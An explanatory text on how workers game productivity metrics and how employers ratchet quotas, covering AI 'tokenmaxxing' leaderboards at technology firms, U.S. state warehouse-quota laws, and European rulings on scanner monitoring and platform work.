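Each of the first ten queries is worth $8 and displaces $4 worth of time with customers, so the best reward is $4. From the eleventh query on, the formula gives a reward of minus $4, so the company should discourage further queries. The formula assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without a specific reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider this reasonable because people may enjoy working up to a point. They also show that if the unmeasured task is essential and people can freely move their effort between it and the measured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and reward neither task.

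Managers often choose the countable task anyway. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones often kept quiet, so new staff in some offices soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with simple numbers. He adds that some employers may want the behaviour they claim to oppose.

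### Inflated AI use at technology firms

In 2026, employees at several American technology companies could see how they ranked in their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems read and write. Some ran up their totals on purpose, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". To climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, Amazon staff reportedly gave AI agents meaningless tasks. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told employees their token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but that several feared managers were watching it anyway. If employees don't believe such a promise, a leaderboard can put as much pressure on them as an official target.

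At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues. Roytburg reports that their total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages about 700 million tokens each, far more text than anyone could read in a month, so the ranking probably depended heavily on who left the most agents running. An April article in Fortune (2026) says the employee took it down two days after the press reported on it. The newsletter article *Tokenmaxxing* reports that engineers at Salesforce had minimum targets for spending on tokens, which is the closest parallel to the query quota.

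A leaderboard can produce more waste than a quota because it sets no stopping point. Nearly everyone at the medical-device company stopped by 220 queries, but someone who wants to stay at the top of a ranking must keep ahead of colleagues who are inflating their totals.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, also describes developers at Microsoft deliberately wasting tokens. Such reports show that this happened at several companies, but not how common it was. Some employers may not have minded much at first. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all invest heavily in AI, so high usage could suit them even when it achieved little. This is the kind of mixed motive Kerr had in mind.

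### What makes an employer lower a standard

Lowering the quota was the opposite of a ratchet. A manager who ratchets would have taken all the counts of 200 as proof that people could manage 200, and might then have asked for 220. Gaming makes this mistake more likely because it makes a hard quota look easier than it is.

Headquarters lowered the quota because of complaints, without first checking the query logs, so it didn't know that nearly a third of the queries were repeated or off-task. Complaints alone are weak evidence, since workers have a reason to call any standard too high. The drillers in Roy's shop who wanted a better price for hinge bases insisted they couldn't work faster, and later did. At the medical-device company, though, the logs supported the complaints.

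Rising bills had a similar effect at the technology firms. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' use of AI by mid-June. A consultant quoted in *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026) gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers who each use $200 worth of tokens a month, which comes to $4 million a month. She said clients' costs had been doubling almost every other month. A spending limit stops people from wasting tokens to impress a manager, but it doesn't lower the output managers expect, so an employee could face higher output targets with less AI to meet them.

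Whether an employer relaxes a standard also depends on who bears the loss from the excess. Amazon dropped Kirorank in May, the same month the gaming became public, amid concern about computing costs. Its leaders had been much less willing to slow its warehouses when an internal team linked speed to injuries. A pointless query costs the employer money immediately, whereas a fast picker ships more orders and bears much of the loss herself if she is injured.

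An employer could also test a quota before the complaints or bills arrive. It could lower the quota in a random half of its branches for three months, read a sample of the queries and compare results. The comparison requires a measure of what the employer wants, such as sales, which the researchers lacked for most of the medical-device company's staff.

Employees can help if they can safely say that a measure is misleading. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, told Amazon's software engineers that results matter more than which tools they use, and called token counts "deeply flawed" as a measure of productivity. An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI should report this as "a finding, not a failing", according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. Yet Terkowitz's memo also encourages managers to look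 at AI users at the 10th and 90th percentiles of their teams and ask the lightest users why they use it so little. Somebody will always be near the bottom, as in Amazon's warehouse rankings, and may run an agent needlessly to avoid that conversation.

Local managers may keep enforcing a standard after headquarters decides to relax it. The medical-device company imposed its quota by formal notice, and every branch applied it at once. It announced the reduction in a memo, and five months later, employees in 15 branches still risked a fine for sending only 150 queries a month.

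## Laws that limit quotas and monitoring in the United States and Europe

The medical-device company's staff had to rely on headquarters, and then on their own branch, to lower the quota. Some workers can now turn to the law instead. California began regulating warehouse quotas in 2022, and at least four other states followed. The European Union has adopted rules for companies that assign work through apps.

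These laws work in several ways. Suppose a stower must put away 300 items an hour or face discipline. A disclosure rule makes her employer tell her the quota but doesn't lower it. A ban on quotas that prevent breaks or safe work could lower it if she can't put away 300 items an hour and still fetch a step stool when she needs one. A limit on data collection could stop the employer from recording every pause, though the employer could still count her items at the end of the shift. A right to human review lets her explain that her scanner was broken, but the reviewer may hold her to the same quota.

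### California's AB 701

California's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (AB 701, 2021) covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Workers from staffing agencies count toward these totals, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

The law defines a quota as a specified speed, or a specified amount of work in a set time, that a worker must meet or risk an "adverse employment action." Shouse Law Group, another law firm, gives dismissal, demotion, a bad review and a pay cut as examples. A target that affects only a bonus, like the one in the warehouse trial with new pickers, may fall outside the definition.

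Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty. They can't punish her for missing a quota they haven't disclosed. An employer that raises the stower's quota from 300 to 320 must tell her before disciplining her for working at 310, but it doesn't have to explain the increase.

The law also bans quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or following safety laws. Suppose a quota requires 2,400 items in eight paid hours, and a worker can handle 320 an hour without stopping. The items would take her seven and a half hours, and two ten-minute rest breaks would leave ten minutes for the toilet, faulty equipment and everything else. She could make a good case that this quota is illegal, because the arithmetic is easy to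 check.

The ban applies when a quota keeps workers from complying with safety law, so a quota that exhausts people without making them break an existing rule is harder to challenge. A worker told to skip the step stool can cite a safety rule, but there may be no rule limiting how often a picker repeats the same twist, even at 3,000 times a shift.

AB 701 treats the time a worker spends complying with safety laws as productive time. This protects her from a warning for being idle, but it can lower her measured rate under a quota in items per hour. If a stower works at a rate of 300 items per hour for 54 minutes and spends six minutes fetching stools, she puts away 270 items. Software that excludes the six minutes gives her a rate of 300, while software that counts them as working time gives her 270. To protect her fully in the second case, the employer would have to lower the quota or credit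 her with the other 30 items.

A worker who believes a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask her employer for a written description of the quota and her own speed data for the last 90 days. The employer has 21 days to comply. If it punishes her within 90 days of a complaint or of her first such request in a calendar year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Workers can also sue to have an unlawful quota suspended.

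Quotas can also rise to offset a higher minimum wage. The California Legislature's *AB-701 Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), a text of the bill from two weeks before it became law, includes a finding that workers then lose some of the benefit of the higher wage. If pay rises from $15 to $16.50 an hour and the quota from 100 items to 110, the employer still pays 15 cents an item. AB 701 doesn't forbid such increases, which have the same effect as cutting a piece rate. They aren't a ratchet, because the wage law causes them, rather than fast work.

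### Later state laws and the federal bill

New York's law took effect in June 2023. It gives workers a right to see their own speed figures and the combined figures for colleagues who do similar work, so a worker whose manager says she is slow can check the comparison. Since June 2025, New York has also required large warehouse employers to assess jobs for the risk of muscle and joint injuries and to reduce the hazards they find.

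Minnesota's law followed in August 2023. Employers must tell workers about a higher quota at least one working day before it applies. The state must open an investigation if a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30 percent above the average for its industry. California's commissioner only has to consider an investigation, and only when the rate is at least 50 percent above the average. But Minnesota's law covers a single warehouse only if it has 250 or more employees.

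Washington's law, in force since July 2024, also requires notice before a new quota applies. An employer that disciplines a worker for low speed must show the worker the quota and the speed data behind the decision. It must also disclose any bonus tied to a quota, which could help workers such as new pickers. Washington is more direct than California in requiring that the time allowed for meeting a quota include time for toilet trips, rest breaks and safety measures. Oregon's similar law took effect in January 2025.

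In May 2024, members of Congress introduced the Warehouse Worker Protection Act to extend such protections nationwide. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Is a ranking a quota?

California's labor commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, cited Amazon in May 2024 for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports 46,697 violations at one site and 12,320 at the other, fined at $100 each for a total of $5,901,700. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, so the fine was about $2,000 per worker.

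Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their colleagues. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024) quotes Labor Commissioner García-Brower's reply that this was "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent.

The dispute depends on whether a ranking sets a "specified" speed. In the earlier example of 100 workers, the safe speed rose from 206 units an hour to about 236 when everyone else sped up. Each week has a particular speed that separates the safe workers from the others, but nobody can know it when the week starts. The wording of the law therefore gives Amazon a reasonable argument that a ranking isn't a quota. But if that argument is right, an employer could replace its numerical targets with a ranking and avoid the rules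 on breaks and safety as well as the duty to disclose.

An employer could announce a number in advance, such as 205. Everyone who beat it would be safe, so workers would no longer have to outperform each other. But if the employer reset the number each month based on the previous month's results, workers would have a collective reason to slow down. The disclosure rule would then have replaced competition among workers with an ordinary ratchet effect.

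Amazon also has a practical objection. The company says it evaluates people over a long period, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. Comparing workers with their colleagues automatically adjusts for a software fault that slows the whole site, whereas a written quota of 300 would put everyone at risk until somebody changed it. That is an advantage, but a written quota could include an exception for such faults, and workers would still know what their employer expected on a normal day.

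Amazon appealed the fine and was still waiting for a hearing in June 2024. The citation therefore reflects the commissioner's interpretation of the law, and a judge may interpret it differently.

### What enforcement has changed

California has also acted against smaller warehouse operators. Kuang (2024) reports that the commissioner's office had made nearly 100 site visits since 2022 and had cited four other employers since the previous autumn, including Sysco and Dollar General. García-Brower estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices and be spared unlawful discipline because of the investigations and the law.

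These figures count notices and citations, and don't measure whether anyone worked more slowly or suffered fewer injuries. A fall in California's injury rate after January 2022 wouldn't by itself show that the state's quota law reduced injuries, because Amazon's rate fell nationally that year, when most states had no such law.

A better test would compare similar warehouses in different states before and after each law took effect. The states acted at different times, which helps, and large employers already send the federal government injury records for each site. Those records don't include quotas, so researchers would also need data on work speed from employers or workers to learn whether a law had changed the pace. They would have to account for better reporting too, since workers who know their rights may report more injuries.

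### Safety law and the pace of work

Before its quota law took effect, Washington State used its general safety law to try to slow the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses. Its Department of Labor and Industries issued four citations covering three sites, alleging that repetitive movements and a fast pace put workers at risk. Amazon appealed these citations and a separate one about delivery drivers in Sumner. In the Sumner citation, the department said the pace made it impractical for drivers to follow Amazon's own safe-lifting training, according to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*.

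After months of testimony, Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four citations against Amazon in July 2024. He found that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the state hadn't persuasively linked the company's high injury rates to specific jobs. The board let his decision stand in October without explanation. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the department planned to appeal to a superior court, which could decide the case again on the same evidence.

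The ruling shows how hard it can be to prove that a work pace is unsafe, but it doesn't establish that Amazon's pace was safe, since the state had the burden of proof. A regulator can know that a warehouse has many injuries without knowing how many would be prevented if pickers handled 260 items an hour instead of 300. Amazon's own analysts disagreed about this even with full access to its data. Quota laws avoid part of the problem when they protect breaks, because a regulator can show that a worker had no time to use the toilet without proving that she was injured.

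The federal government settled a similar dispute with Amazon. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, had inspected ten Amazon sites starting in 2022 and was about to go to trial over the risk of back and joint injuries. In December 2024 the US Department of Labor announced an agreement covering several hundred thousand workers at Amazon sites under federal jurisdiction. Amazon paid $145,000, well under a dollar per worker.

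The agreement requires Amazon to assess physical risks at every covered site each year, test ways of reducing them and let workers raise concerns anonymously. It also records changes that Amazon had already made at some sites, including adjustable workstations and job rotation. These changes could make each movement less harmful, but the commitments the department announced do not limit how many movements a worker makes. The agreement was due to last until December 2026, and either side could seek to end it after a year.

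Amazon stressed that OSHA had withdrawn nine of the ten citations in the settlement. The company accepted only one, about handling televisions at a site in Illinois. A Labor Department spokesperson told Supply Chain Dive that Amazon was still paying more than 90 percent of the penalties for all ten. The settlement left open a federal investigation into whether Amazon had hidden its true injury rates.

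### Scanner records in France

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows employers to collect personal data only as far as they need it for a legitimate purpose. CNIL, the French data regulator, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator objected to three scanner indicators and to Amazon keeping all workers' detailed scanner data and statistics for 31 days.

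One indicator, which Amazon called the "stow machine gun", flagged any item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. One item every 1.25 seconds is 2,880 an hour, several times what stowers normally do, so the flag was mainly useful for catching errors. A second indicator recorded when a scanner had been inactive for more than ten minutes, and a third recorded shorter gaps. The regulator thought that workers might have to justify any pause, however brief.

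Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled all three indicators lawful in December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports the reasoning. The court found that the first indicator identified mistakes without pressing anyone to work faster, and that the second ignored brief pauses and didn't restrict legal breaks. The regulator had described the third as covering any gap of one to ten minutes, but the court found that it applied only immediately before and after scheduled breaks.

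The court agreed with the regulator about the 31 days because Amazon hadn't shown that it needed each detailed indicator for that long to plan work, coach people or assess them. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin of recent court decisions, confirms that the court cut the fine to €15 million.

The regulator had suggested that weekly totals would be enough for assessing workers. If an employer kept only those, a stower could pause for several minutes and make up the time later without having to explain herself. This would give her back some of the freedom the Hawthorne wiremen had when they smoothed out their reports. But the employer could still raise her target, because the weekly totals would show if her average climbed from 280 to 300. The regulator also accepted that Amazon's high performance targets could justify using scanners, so the case did not address whether the targets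 were too high.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery platforms. Governments had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive requires platforms to tell workers how their automated systems monitor them and make decisions, including the main factors in those decisions and how a worker's own behaviour influences them. This goes further than American disclosure laws. A delivery rider could learn that her fast trips help shorten later time limits, as Chinese riders suspected theirs did. Platforms must also give notice before making changes that affect working conditions. It's less clear whether they must give notice when a time limit falls because the same software has processed another month of faster trips, since nobody has changed the system.

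A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for written reasons and a review. Human involvement helps more if the reviewer can consider causes of delay, such as a slow restaurant kitchen or a locked gate, than if the reviewer only confirms that the rider was late. At Amazon, a manager heard the Washington State worker's explanation for the idle time and still issued a warning.

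The directive bans the use of automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health, which is the closest it comes to limiting the pace of work. Platforms must assess these risks, including the risk of accidents. The directive doesn't specify how short a delivery time must be to create undue pressure, so regulators and courts will have to decide.

Many governments were not ready for the Platform Work Directive's deadline. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech rules to start in January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private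 company. Where a national law is missing, they must rely on judges to interpret existing law in line with the directive. The European Commission can also take the government to court.

The directive doesn't cover ordinary warehouses or offices, and Germany had no plans to extend its rules to them. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. By then the Commission had begun consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, which could include such rules.

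### Raising a quota because workers met it

None of these laws forbids an employer to raise a standard because workers met it. If stowers with a quota of 300 average 330, their employer can make 330 the new quota. Minnesota requires the employer to tell them one working day ahead. All five American states with quota laws require it to make sure workers can still take their breaks, but none requires it to explain the increase.

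A ban on unsafe quotas limits how far an employer can raise a quota in response to faster work. Suppose 340 units an hour is the fastest pace that leaves time for breaks and safe technique. The employer can't lawfully demand 350, but it can still move from 300 to 340 in steps as workers show what they can do. Until the quota reaches 340, workers have the same reason to hold back as they had before the ban.

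Disclosure could help workers recognise a ratchet, though the new pickers in the warehouse trial knew the rule and hardly reacted to it. The 90 days of personal data available under California's law would not cover enough time to show that a quota had risen after each of several good years. A union would have better evidence for negotiations if it saved every quota notice and the combined speed figures available under New York's law.

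A law aimed at the ratchet itself could let employers raise quotas only when equipment or methods change. Lincoln Electric made a similar promise about its piece rates. To stop employers from using trivial changes as an excuse, a regulator would need to judge how much faster each new method was.

Lawmakers could instead freeze targets for a year at a time, which would be easier to enforce. But a freeze could make the ratchet worse if it let employers choose which output to count when setting the next target. Suppose a picker can manage 120 units an hour against a target of 100, and her monthly score is her speed divided by the target. Her employer sets next year's target halfway between 100 and her speed in the last month of this year. If she works at full speed that month, she scores 1.20 and then 1.09 in each of the next 12 months, for a total of 14.29. If she slows to 100 that month, she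 scores 1.00 and then 1.20 in each of the next 12 months, for a total of 15.40. If the employer had to use her average for the whole year, she would do better to work at full speed throughout, with a two-year total of 27.49, compared with 26.40 if she held back for the entire first year. A freeze would therefore need a second rule requiring employers to base the next target on the full year's output.
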